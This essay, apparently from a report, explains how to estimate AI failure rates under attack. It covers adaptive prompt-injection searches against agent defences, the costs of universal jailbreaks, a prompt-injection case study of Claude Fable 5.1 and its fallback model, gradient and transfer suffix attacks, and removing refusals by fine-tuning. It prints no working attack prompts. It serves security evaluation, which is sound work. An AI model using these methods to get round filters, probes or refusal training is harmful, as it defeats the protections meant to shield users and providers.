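The defences changed the prompt, trained the model on known attacks, put a separate filter in front of the model, or relied on a check that the attacker supposedly did not know about. The attacks all used the same loop of proposing candidates, scoring them, and revising the best. Nasr and colleagues ran the loop with gradients, reinforcement learning, a search guided by a language model, or human testers, depending on the defence.

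The search had up to 800 queries for each of 80 tasks in which an AI agent meets planted text. Its results depended heavily on the model behind the defence:

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro: static attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro: search | GPT-5 Mini: static attack | GPT-5 Mini: search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Marking out trusted text | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Repeating the user's instructions | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
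| PIGuard, a filter | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| MELON, a secret check | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The search succeeded at least 95% of the time against defenses that mark out trusted text and repeat the user's instructions, on every model tested except GPT-5 Mini.

The GPT-5 Mini results also show why a static test can be useless for comparing defences. The static attack never worked on that model, even without a defence, so an evaluator who relied on it would have rated every configuration equally safe. With the search, success rates ranged from 47% to 81% across the eight configurations tested.

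The attacks did not need many queries. Counting only the tasks on which the search succeeded, the median was 13 queries against an undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro, 58 against an undefended GPT-5 Mini, and 110 against GPT-5 Mini with the MELON defence. Most searches stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries, and Nasr and colleagues suspect that several separate searches would achieve more than one long one.

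In the June 2026 campaign against Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, almost all confirmed jailbreaks came from attacks that rewrote their prompts after refusals, and successes also came early. An evaluator with a fixed number of queries may therefore learn more by restarting the search several times than by running one long search.

The attacker's knowledge of the defence also affects these results. The MELON defence runs the agent a second time with a neutral task in place of the user's request. If the agent takes the same action both times, the planted text probably caused it. A search given no information about this check succeeded 76% of the time against one open model, Llama-3.3-70B. When Nasr and colleagues gave the search a full description of the defence, the success rate rose to 95%.

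In the tests against filters, the search received the filter's confidence score, which an outside customer would rarely see. The success rates above 90% against three of the four filters therefore apply to a better-informed attacker than most providers face. AISI's work with only a blocked-or-allowed signal suggests that hiding the score would increase the number of queries an attacker needs but would not rule out success.

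### The price of a universal jailbreak

To estimate the dollar costs in FAR.AI's July 2026 leaderboard, Timm and colleagues assembled 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly adapted from public sources. They combined these at random into 1,000 candidate jailbreaks, and an experienced tester put together another 500. The harmful requests covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and hacking.

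Each candidate went through three rounds:

1. The researchers tried it on eight requests in each subject and kept it for that subject if it worked on at least half.
2. They tried the survivors on 24 new requests, again requiring success on half.
3. They ran what was left on all 72 requests in the subject. A candidate that worked on at least 75% counted as a universal jailbreak.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random candidates | Among 500 expert candidates | Average cost per jailbreak, random search |
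|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

Each average is the total spent on a model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. The averages include only the price of the queries, so an attacker who first had to build FAR.AI's tools would pay more. Timm and colleagues also estimate what a careful attacker would spend to find one jailbreak for a given subject. Outside biology, the estimates were $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

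For a model with no universal jailbreaks, the leaderboard gives the cost as ">$14.2k". The calculation starts from

expected cost = cost per query × queries per candidate × candidates tried

with a further correction for candidates that are nearly the same. If none of 1,000 random candidates works, the rule of three puts the share that would work at no more than about 3 in 1,000. An attacker drawing from the same pool would then have to try at least 333 candidates on average, and testing that many costs about $14,200.

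The figure is a lower bound on the average cost, so a lucky attacker could pay less. If 3 candidates in 1,000 worked, someone who tried only 100 would have a 26% chance of finding one. The bound also mostly reflects the size of the test. It is $14,200 for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in every subject, and for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in biology, so it can't be used to rank those results.

The study's main limitation is that it tested only static attacks. Timm and colleagues left out methods that search against the live model, such as boundary point jailbreaking, because running them on so many candidates was too expensive. They note that these methods can be particularly effective against the best-defended models, where static attacks tend to stop working. An adaptive attacker might therefore need to spend less than the $14,200.

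Errors by the automated judges may also have hidden some jailbreaks. In a check against human labels, the judges missed 23.6% of harmful answers and wrongly flagged 2.3% of harmless ones. With those error rates, a jailbreak would have to work on about 98% of requests to reach a measured 75%. In biology, the judges missed a third of harmful answers. If those misses were spread evenly, even a perfect jailbreak would measure only 67%, below the 75% mark. They can't be spread evenly, because an earlier version of Grok had ten universal jailbreaks in biology. Still, the misses make a recorded zero in biology weaker evidence that no universal jailbreak exists.

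An attacker who doesn't care where information comes from can also try several providers. The $58 for Grok 4.5 may then matter more than anything Anthropic or OpenAI has done, at least for requests that Grok can answer well.

An attacker may also combine models. Anthropic reports that a testing firm, Trajectory Labs, spent about 74 hours and 6,500 requests on Fable 5.1 without getting a complete working exploit from it alone. In four sessions, the testers got one by having a less capable model supply the decisive steps. Anthropic expects that weaker models could do about as well unaided. If so, these sessions are weak evidence about Fable 5.1, but checking this would require a comparison run without it.

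### The skill of the attacker

Two attackers with the same API and the same number of queries can get very different results. In FAR.AI's tests, 6.3% of random candidates worked universally on Grok 4.5, compared with 77% of those an expert chose. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the rates were 1.8% and 46%. The expert drew on the same techniques but mostly knew which to leave out.

Nasr and colleagues compared their automated search with people in a contest that had more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. On the 29 scenarios that both attempted, the search succeeded in 69% within 800 queries, while at least one person succeeded in every scenario. Three people attempted all 29. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. An evaluator could reasonably use that search to estimate how often one capable person would succeed, but not how often at least one person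 in a large group would.

When a language model does the attacking, its success depends partly on its own ability. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues tested more than 500 pairs of attacking and target models in 2025. More capable models made better attackers, and success fell sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. An evaluator who tests a new model with last year's attacking model may therefore record a low failure rate mainly because the attacker is weak. The rate can also go out of date as stronger models become available to attackers, even if the target doesn't change.

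### A worked case: prompt injection against Claude Fable 5.1

Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 gives three prompt injection results that appear to contradict one another. The security firm Gray Swan supplied the attacks for all three.

| Attacks | Scenarios | Attempts allowed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,804 attacks chosen because they worked on several models | 37, covering coding, tool use and computer use | 15 | 1.0% chance of success |
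| Automated attacker trained by search | 40, coding only | 200 per scenario | Success in 31 of 40 scenarios |
| Stronger version, trained longer on more varied attacks | The same 40 | 200 per scenario | Success in 38 of 40 scenarios |

The benchmark in the top row uses *transfer attacks*, which people developed against other models. All three results leave out Anthropic's *probes*, which check material for signs of prompt injection before the model acts on it.

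The difference between the 1% and 95% failure probabilities can't be attributed to the better attacker alone, because the tests differ in several other ways. The card contains enough detail to separate some of them.

**Attempts and type of task.** The 1.0% covers three kinds of task, and the figure for coding alone is 0.3%. The trained attackers also had 200 attempts instead of 15. In the middle row, 9.26% of the 8,000 attempts succeeded, which is about 741 successes across 31 scenarios. If those successes were spread evenly, a random 15 attempts per scenario would include at least one success in about 67% of scenarios. If they were as concentrated as possible, with almost every attempt working in a few scenarios and only one working in many others, the figure would be about 15%. The same calculation for the stronger attacker gives between 60% and 95%. The extra attempts therefore explain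 part of the gap, but even 15% is about 50 times the 0.3% for transfer attacks.

**The fallback model.** When Fable 5.1's filters for hacking or biology block a request, an older model answers in its place. For hacking, that model is Claude Opus 4.8. It answered about half of the coding runs in the transfer benchmark, 95% of the requests from the first trained attacker, and about 64% of those from the stronger one. The success rates look very different when separated by which model answered:

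| Model that answered | Transfer attacks | Trained attacker | Stronger attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older fallback model | 1 of 1,653 | 9.77% | about 89% |
| Fable 5.1 itself | 4 of 5,471 | 0 of 369 | 0 of 2,826 |

The 89% follows from the other published figures, because all the stronger attacker's successes came through the fallback model. That model resisted nearly all the transfer attacks, so the gap between the tests must be due at least partly to differences in the attacks, the scenarios or both.

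The zeros in the bottom row are encouraging, but they do not prove that Fable 5.1 is immune. If the 2,826 trials were independent, the rule of three would put the attack success rate below about 0.1%. But the trials came from only 40 scenarios, and Fable 5.1 answered only the requests that its filters had let through. Gray Swan also did the training for at least the first trained attacker on earlier Claude models, then ran it unchanged. An attacker trained on Fable 5.1 itself might do better.

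A company using the product still has to count the fallback model's failures, because that model takes the harmful action. For that company, 38 of 40 is the relevant result, and the zeros mainly help Anthropic decide what to fix. A safeguard against one kind of misuse can also weaken a system against another. Here, the filter that stops Fable 5.1 from helping hackers hands many coding tasks to a model that is easier to hijack.

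Gray Swan trained both attackers on the same 40 scenarios it then used to test them. Anthropic reports no results on coding scenarios the attackers had not seen, so the card doesn't show how much this training helped. An evaluator could find out by training the attacker on 20 of the scenarios and testing it on the other 20.

Anthropic argues that these tests make attacks easier than they are in reality, because real attackers usually don't know the exact setup they are attacking, and repeated attempts make it more likely that someone notices. It describes the stronger attacker as a useful stress test, not a model of expected threats.

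The argument is strong for an outsider who attacks one company's private system. It is weaker for widely used products, since an attacker can rehearse on their own account. An attacker can also spread attempts across many victims. The card gives the example of sending one email to a thousand inboxes. If each email had an independent 0.07% chance of success, the attacker would have about a 50% chance of compromising at least one recipient, and no recipient would see more than one attempt. The first trained attacker also had a harder task in one respect than a real attacker, who could train on the current model.

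Anthropic's probes cut the stronger attacker's success rate from 56.87% of attempts to 12.80%, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios. The probes would therefore protect most people who receive one malicious file, but would do little against someone who can try 200 versions. By default, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, also blocks actions that look dangerous, but the coding tests did not include this protection. In a separate test of agents that use a web browser, no attack succeeded in 110 scenarios with both protections on.

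The choice of attacker also changed which model looked safest. These are the shares of attempts that succeeded in the coding tests, with extended thinking on and probes off:

| Model | Trained attacker | Stronger attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% |
| Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% |
| Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% |

Opus 5 did better than Fable 5.1 against the first attacker but much worse against the stronger one, so a company that chose between them on the first test alone would have picked the worse one for the stronger attacker. Sonnet 5 had the lowest failure rate against both attackers, but its 0.3% against the first would have been a poor guide to its 19.47% against the stronger one.

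Training an attacker does not always raise the measured rate. When agents operated a computer through its screen, a trained attacker succeeded in 2 of 2,800 attempts, once each in two of the 14 scenarios. Fifteen attempts picked at random from a scenario's 200 would include a success about 1% of the time, averaged across scenarios. The transfer attacks had a 4.1% chance of succeeding within 15 attempts on this kind of task. The two results come from different scenarios, but a real attacker could use either method, so an evaluator should run both and use the higher result as the lower bound.

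For an attacker who reuses known attacks on a coding agent, the best available failure rate is 0.3% within 15 attempts, without probes. For one who can practise on a close copy of the target and make 200 attempts, it is 36 of 40 scenarios, with probes on. Most real attackers probably fall between these two cases, and the card has no measurements for that range. Estimates for Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, should not reuse these figures without adjustment, because a change in the filters, or in which model answers blocked requests, could substantially raise or lower the failure rate.

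## How gradients and attacks built on other models change the estimate

An attacker with only an API has to work out from the replies which changes to an input help. An attacker with the weights can calculate this. For an image classifier, the useful quantity is the *margin*, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any wrong class. The classifier makes an error when the margin falls below zero. The gradient consists of one number g for each value in the image, giving the rate at which the margin changes with that value. If the attacker changes the values by small amounts δ, then

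change in margin ≈ g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

Suppose the attacker may change each value by at most ε. Under this formula, the attacker lowers the margin most by changing every value by the full ε, in whichever direction reduces it. The margin then falls by ε(|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |gₙ|).

A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. If all the gradients have the same size g, the attacker lowers the margin by 3,072εg. Someone who picked each direction at random would typically change the margin by only √3,072 × εg, or about 55εg, and would raise it as often as lower it. The gradient therefore makes a change of the same size about 55 times as effective. The formula is accurate only for small changes, so attackers usually take many small steps and recalculate the gradient after each one.

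### Image classifiers with and without defences

CIFAR-10 is a standard test set of small photographs in ten classes. With the usual limit of 8 steps per pixel value, these are the results for one ordinary classifier with no defence:

| Test | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 94.78% |
| Query-only attack, 100 queries per image | 39.38% |
| Query-only attack, 2,500 queries per image | 0.09% |
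| AutoAttack, which uses gradients | 0.0% |

The query-only results come from *Adversarial Attack on Attackers* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2022), and the last row comes from RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended image classifiers. AutoAttack, the leaderboard's standard test, combines white-box and black-box attacks, so the 0.0% may not be due to gradients alone.

The query-only attack comes from *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019). It recolours a random square of the image, keeps the change if it reduces the margin in the output scores, and repeats. On ImageNet, a test set of larger photographs in 1,000 classes, it fooled an undefended classifier on every image the classifier had got right. It needed 73 queries per image on average, and no more than 11 for half the images.

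An attacker who can see an undefended image classifier's output scores and make a few thousand queries does almost as well as one with the weights. The weights matter more when queries are scarce or the scores are hidden. Chen and colleagues note that attackers who see only the predicted class typically need thousands of queries to achieve much.

A defence can widen the gap between the two access levels without making the model more robust. Chen and colleagues slightly altered the output scores of the same classifier, so that changes that brought an image closer to being misclassified often appeared to take it further away. After 2,500 queries, accuracy was 80.59% with the defence and 0.09% without it. But the defence hardly changed the classifier's decisions, so nearly all the altered images that were misclassified before would still be misclassified. Chen and colleagues say that their method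 does not improve robustness against white-box attackers. An evaluator who ran only the query attack would report a failure rate of about 19% for a system that someone with the weights could make fail almost every time.

Adversarial training gives more lasting protection because it changes the model's decisions. The best defended CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench classifies 93.68% of ordinary images correctly, and 73.71% under the strongest known attack. Its failure rate rises from about 6% to about 26% when an attacker has the weights. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the best model classifies 75.22% of ordinary images correctly, and 42.66% under attack.

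*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the 30 defended ImageNet models on RobustBench classify an average of 73.12% of ordinary images correctly, but only 46.69% when an attacker can change each pixel value by at most 4 steps. Defended models are also less accurate on ordinary images than the best undefended model, by an average of 5.85 percentage points for the ten most robust CIFAR-10 models and about 13 points for the ten most robust ImageNet models. A company that adopts one of these models therefore accepts a higher natural failure rate in return for a lower failure rate under attack.

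### Why gradients help less with text

A gradient describes the effect of very small changes to an input, such as raising a pixel value from 120 to 121. An attacker can't change a token slightly, only replace it with another, and a gradient predicts the effect of that replacement poorly.

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, added a string of tokens, called a suffix, to a harmful request and searched for a suffix that made the model likely to begin its reply by agreeing. With 20 tokens and a vocabulary of 32,000, there are 640,000 ways to replace a single token. The researchers used the gradient only to shortlist replacements. They then ran the model on a random sample from the shortlist, kept the replacement that worked best, and started again.

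This takes far more computation than attacking an image. Nasr and colleagues describe the method as needing 500 steps with 512 trials each, or 256,000 runs of the model for one suffix.

The search also has a less exact target. An image attack lowers the margin, and the model fails when the margin becomes negative. A text attack of this kind aims for a few agreeable opening words, but the rest of the reply may still be useless. Rando and colleagues point out that nobody can write harmfulness as a formula for an attack to optimise. They add that many successful human attacks rely on invented personas or long conversations, which are hard to find by automatic search.

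The method still worked well on the open models of 2023. Zou and colleagues developed one suffix for each model on 25 harmful requests and tested it on others. With its suffix added, Vicuna-7B attempted to answer 98% of the new requests, and Llama-2-7B-Chat attempted 84%. The best earlier automatic method reached 98% on Vicuna and 35% on Llama-2, so Vicuna was already easy to break.

Later researchers mostly turned to other methods. The jailbreak survey *SoK*, by Xu, Hu and colleagues, lists 34 attacks published since 2023, only six of which need the target's weights. Nasr and colleagues call current gradient attacks on language models "still unreliable" and generally recommend attacks that work directly on the text. But gradients can still work well in particular cases. Against one defence that adds a protective prompt, their gradient attack succeeded 96% of the time, compared with 98% for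 an attacking model trained by reinforcement learning.

### When the white-box test gives the lower rate

An evaluator may therefore find that a model fails less often in a white-box test than in a black-box one. Ehghaghi and colleagues found this with Qwen3-4B, which failed 36% of the time in the white-box test and 98% of the time in the black-box test. The lower figure is not evidence that publishing the weights made the model safer.

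The same thing happens with images, where researchers understand the causes better. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested a classifier of handwritten digits whose developers had trained it to resist a different kind of change. These are its accuracies under attack:

| Attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| Gradient attack, one run | 69.2% |
| Gradient attack, best of 10 runs | 51.3% |
| Gradient attack, best of 100 runs | 36.0% |
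| Query-only attack, one run | 2.4% |

The errors were still there, but a search that followed the gradients missed them. Researchers call this *gradient masking*. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a leading 2018 conference and found that seven depended on it. Some used steps that have no gradient, such as rounding. Others added randomness, or passed the input through so many stages of computation that the gradient vanished or became too large to use.

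Athalye and colleagues got around all of these problems, breaking six of the seven defences completely and one partly. If a step had no usable gradient, they ran the defence as normal but used a smooth approximation of that step to calculate the gradient. The same technique later helped to lower a more recent model's accuracy under attack on RobustBench from 75.28% to 73.10%, and the model lost first place as a result.

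Even a reasonable gradient attack can miss errors when run alone. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) retested defended ImageNet models on 1,000 images. One classified 48.4% correctly under a 100-step gradient attack but 42.4% under AutoAttack.

Athalye and colleagues list several signs that a gradient attack is failing for technical reasons:

- A black-box attack succeeds more often.
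- Random changes cause errors that the gradient attack missed.
- Allowing much larger changes does not raise the success rate.
- The attack falls short of 100% even with no limit on the size of the change.

The last two need adapting for text, because there is usually no limit on what the attacker may send. An evaluator can instead vary the length of the suffix or the number of search steps. It is also useful to run the attack on the model without the defence. If the attack fails there too, its failure on the defended model is no evidence that the defence works.

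### Setting the white-box estimate

Someone who holds the weights can run any query attack on their own copy, and no provider will charge for the queries, limit their rate or close the account. A white-box test that gives a lower rate than a black-box one was therefore too weak, and the estimate has to be at least as high as the best result from any lesser access:

white-box estimate ≥ the largest of the rates measured with gradients, with output scores, and with replies only

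This assumes that the tests share the same model, requests and failure event, and that the white-box attacker can run the attack that produced the highest rate. Querying a private copy requires hardware, which is easy to get for a model as small as Qwen3-4B but could be an obstacle for a very large one. A rate measured on a commercial service may also include failures of components that the attacker's copy lacks, such as a fallback model.

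The evaluator can often raise the estimate further by counting every request that at least one attack broke. If a gradient attack breaks 60 of 100 requests and a query attack breaks 70, the combined rate could be anywhere from 70% to 100%, depending on how many requests both attacks broke. The evaluator therefore has to keep each attack's result for each request. The combined rate applies only to an attacker with enough budget for both attacks, so the estimate for an attacker limited to the query attack stays at 70%.

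Even the combined rate is only a lower bound for someone with the weights, who can also fine-tune the model to remove its refusals.

### Practising on another model

An attacker who can only chat with a closed model may still use gradients by computing them on a different model. Zou and colleagues developed suffixes on the open models Vicuna and Guanaco, then tried them on closed models with 388 new harmful requests. These are the shares of requests that the models attempted to answer:

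| Closed model | Request alone | One suffix | Any of four suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 29.1% | 46.9% |
| PaLM-2 | 0.0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |
| Claude 1 | 0.0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |

The attacks in the right-hand column used at most four attempts per request. The hundreds of thousands of trials used to find the suffixes all ran on open models, where no provider could see them. An estimate for "chat only, four attempts" that left out this preparation would have been close to zero for most of these models.

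All five models are long out of date, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones, but the differences between the models are more useful. GPT-3.5 was the easiest target, and Vicuna was partly a copy of it because its developers had trained it on ChatGPT's replies. Zou and colleagues thought this similarity might explain the result, since attacks on image classifiers were already known to transfer better between a model and its copies. They proposed testing this by training similar copies of Claude and GPT-4 and seeing whether the success rates rose. Claude's chat interface also appeared to have a separate input filter, which could account for some of the difference.

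A 2024 follow-up, *Stronger Universal and Transfer Attacks by Suppressing Refusals*, found that a suffix developed on only one model and one request could still transfer. Out of 50 suffixes made on Llama-2, the best one for each target worked on 86% of requests to Mistral, 56% to Vicuna and 50% to GPT-3.5-Turbo. These rates apply to an attacker who already knows which suffix to use, and finding that out would require trying a number of them on the target first.

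RobustBench includes a case where attacks transferred between closely related models. One CIFAR-10 model, built on top of another defended model, had 71.28% accuracy under AutoAttack. Its accuracy fell to 64.20% when evaluators added gradient attacks developed on the original model, which exposed errors the standard test had missed. A white-box test should therefore include attacks developed on models related to the target as well as attacks on the target's own weights.

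Recent results for closed language models also suggest that an attack's success depends on which model the attacker practiced on. In the Claude Fable 5.1 tests, the prompt injection attacker trained on earlier Claude models succeeded only when an older Claude model answered in Fable 5.1's place. Fable 5.1 itself answered only a few requests, so the tests are limited evidence that the attack does not transfer to it.

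An attack can also fail to transfer because it fits the practice model too closely. Zou and colleagues found that running their search for longer sometimes made a suffix less effective on other models. In Go, the program trained to beat KataGo rarely beat other leading programs, but people who had learned its strategy could beat them. An evaluator who only replays saved prompts will miss attacks by people who understand why a prompt worked and adapt it.

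If no suitable related model exists, an attacker may be able to build a rough one from the target's own answers. Chen and colleagues tested such an attack on their undefended CIFAR-10 classifier. They trained stand-in models to imitate the classifier and used them to guide the attack's queries. After 100 queries per image, the classifier's accuracy was 13.50%, compared with 39.38% under the ordinary query attack. The attack also used many test images, which a real attacker might not have.

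### Adjusting the estimate for a closed model

The access field for a chat attacker should list the other models the attacker can practise on. Those closest to the target are usually an open model from the same developer, an earlier version that is still available, and open models trained on the target's replies. The evaluator then needs a separate test for an attacker who has both chat access and those models.

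Suppose a company offers a closed model and has published a smaller version of it. Testers who use only the closed model's chat window make 50 attempts at each of 100 harmful requests and break 12 requests. Another tester spends two weeks attacking the smaller model, picks the ten most promising attacks without querying the closed model, and then tries all ten on the closed model for each request. These attacks break 30 requests, including 8 of the 12 already broken. Together the testers have broken 12 + 30 − 8 = 34 requests.

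| Attacker | Budget | Measured failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Chat only | 50 attempts per request | 12% |
| Chat, plus weights of the open version | Two weeks of preparation, 10 attempts per request | 30% |
| Chat, plus weights of the open version | Two weeks of preparation, 60 attempts per request | 34% |

Since anyone can download the open version, the 12% applies only to attackers who lack the time, skill or hardware to practise on it. If someone publishes the ten attacks, the figure will no longer apply to those attackers either. The middle row also shows that a limit on attempts gives less protection against an attacker who has prepared elsewhere.

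If the ten prepared attacks had broken only 5 requests, the estimate for the better-equipped attacker with 60 attempts would still be at least 12%, because that attacker could also use the chat-only methods. The low result would show that these particular attacks transferred badly. Before treating it as evidence about other attacks, the evaluator should try several practice models, stop some searches early, and let the tester revise the attacks after seeing the closed model's replies. In the STACK experiments, attacks developed on an unrelated practice model, without any queries to the target, still succeeded on a third of the requests.

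A developer can also run the test that Zou and colleagues proposed, which is to train a small model on its closed model's replies and attack the small model. This would give some idea of the risk before an outsider releases a similar copy. No one can withdraw an open model once people have downloaded it, and attacks built on a new one may transfer better than attacks built on any model that existed at the time of the test. The estimate for a closed model can therefore go out of date when another company publishes weights, even if the closed model hasn't changed.

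## How to estimate failure when attackers can change the weights

Someone who runs a model on their own computers avoids the provider's filters, logging, rate limits and bans. The only safeguards left are those trained into the weights, and further training can remove them too.

### Removing refusals

An attacker who can change a model's weights needs little data or training to stop it from refusing. *Fool's Gold* (2026) reviews attacks that weakened safety training by fine-tuning on a handful of harmful examples, including one that needed only a single prompt and left the model about as useful as before. Other attacks require no training and instead find and remove the part of the model's internal activity that produces refusals.

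*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested nine such attacks on 21 open models with up to 8 billion parameters, trying 40 settings for each attack. It scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more compliant, specific and convincing answers, and counted only modified models that had lost no more than a tenth of their score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Every model had a worst-case score above 0.74, including five that other researchers had specially defended.

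The score measures the quality of answers, so 0.74 does not mean that 74% of requests succeeded. When Hossain and colleagues dropped the limit on lost ability, some models looked more harmful but might no longer have been capable enough to help anyone do harm.

### Fine-tuning through an API

A fine-tuning API gives customers some power to change the weights while the provider keeps possession of them. The provider can reject suspicious training examples, adjust the training to preserve refusals, and test the new model before the customer can use it. It can also keep its usual filters, logs and bans.

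Screening the fine-tuning examples is not enough by itself. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers jailbroke GPT-3.5 in 2023 by fine-tuning it on as few as ten examples. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that fine-tuning small models on ten harmless question-and-answer pairs substantially weakened their refusals. A screen for harmful content would be unlikely to reject those pairs.

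Suppose a provider's screen rejects 90% of openly harmful uploads, and its test of the finished model catches 60% of the harmful models trained on uploads that pass. Someone who uploads openly harmful examples then has a 0.1 × 0.4 = 4% chance of getting a harmful model, and an evaluator who tried only such uploads would report that figure. But if harmless-looking examples work just as well and always pass the screen, the chance rises to 40%. If the attacker also uses three accounts and the test results are independent, the chance of getting at least one harmful model is 1 − 0.6^3, or about 78%.

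### From refusals to abilities

For a reasonably skilled attacker with the weights, the chance of getting past a model's refusals is close to 1. That figure is nearly the same for every open model, so it is no help in deciding which ones are safe to publish. A more useful failure event is that the model gives harmful help that works:

P(working help) = P(no refusal) × P(help works | no refusal)

Suppose a model can give working help with some crime 30% of the time, and the safeguards on a closed service let 2% of requests through. A customer of that service gets working help 0.6% of the time, but someone with the weights gets it 30% of the time. Better refusal training would lower only the first figure. A model that could do the task only 1% of the time would be much safer to publish, even if it never refused.

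The attacker can also retry without limit, which helps most when success is easy to check. A hacker can often run a program to see whether it works. If each attempt independently has a 30% chance of success, at least one of ten will succeed about 97% of the time. Someone with ten sets of biological instructions might need a laboratory and several months to find out which one works.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

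OpenAI measured ability in this way before it released the open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to make the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, as capable as possible in biology and hacking. They assumed an attacker with expert staff, specialist data and perhaps millions of dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to train such a model from scratch.

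They first trained the model with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to almost 0%, and it kept its scores on general tests. For biology, they then trained it to search the web and work through specialist problems. For hacking, they trained it on 264 exercises from security competitions.

They compared the results with three open models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with OpenAI's closed model o3. For biology, they used a version of o3 that does not refuse. OpenAI had already judged o3 below its "High" capability level, the level at which a model could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats.

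Refusals can make test scores misleading. The released gpt-oss scored zero on one biology test because it refused to answer, but the fine-tuned version did better than human experts. The fine-tuned version did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse than o3 on the other three. On a set of outside tests, it roughly matched o3 and scored about three to five points higher than DeepSeek's model with web browsing.

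Fine-tuning made little difference to hacking performance. The original model had never refused these exercises, so fine-tuning had no refusals to remove. Every version scored below o3, and none of the models completed a simulated network attack without hints. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisory group concluded that the fine-tuned model had not reached High capability in either area.

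Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the rival open models, so their test probably overstated how much gpt-oss added to what was already available. But they used fairly small training sets and simple tools, and they did not retrain the model on the hazardous biology text that OpenAI had filtered out, so another attacker might get more harmful capability from the same weights.

The comparison with o3 also covers only ability, and leaves out that OpenAI can ban people who misuse o3 but can't ban anyone from using gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues add that a series of open models could reach a dangerous level of ability even if each is only slightly better than the last, so a developer has to look at absolute ability as well as the improvement over existing models.

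### Training a model to resist changes

Some developers have tried to make safeguards harder to remove. One method, TAR, trains a model against a simulated attacker who fine-tunes it for a small number of steps. Another, RepNoise, pushes the model's internal representation of harmful material towards random noise.

Neither defence held up well when other researchers tested it. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) describes how an earlier team overturned the original conclusions about both methods by changing details such as the random seed, the prompt format or the training data. Its own experiments kept the attack and data fixed and changed only the length of the fine-tuning, which was enough to erode the defences. The attacker decides how long to train, and someone who can run 100 steps can usually run 1,000. An evaluator should therefore keep increasing the number of steps until the failure rate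 stops rising, and report the failure rate at every length tested.

An attacker may also choose a method that the defence was not designed for. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) shows that attackers can jailbreak models protected by TAR, or a similar method, SEAM, without fine-tuning. Hossain and colleagues cite a review that found the same gap between claims and later tests. Developers often report that their defences withstand thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, but the best result in outside tests was several hundred.

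*Unlearning* tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, so that it can't give useful answers even if it stops refusing. Che and colleagues applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and tested it on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological weapons. For six of the methods, a single training step on 64 extracts from non-hazardous biology papers raised the score by more than 25 percentage points. The model had evidently kept most of the knowledge that unlearning was meant to remove.

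TAR, used here as an unlearning method, was the exception, because only one of nine fine-tuning attacks raised its score by more than ten points. But its conversation score fell from 0.78 to 0.12, and it often had trouble producing fluent text. A claim of tamper resistance means little without the model's scores on ordinary tasks, since a model that can barely write is hard to misuse but also has little legitimate use.

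### Filtering the training data

A developer can also keep dangerous material out of the training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. For the most strictly filtered model, they removed about 8% of the documents in the main training set because they contained terms linked to biological threats. They saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

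The filtered models still resisted after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out. The best defences added after training had withstood less than a tenth as many steps.

This is less impressive in dollar terms. The attack took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 processors, or 34 processor-hours, which would cost $170 at $5 per processor-hour. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run several thousand more. They expect the data to be harder to get, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material would take more expertise to collect.

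The cost can be very low for an attacker who already has the data. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) studied models that work with protein sequences instead of ordinary text. Fine-tuning on the missing data restored almost all the performance lost by filtering out viral proteins, at about $50 a run. Larger models took more computing power to restore.

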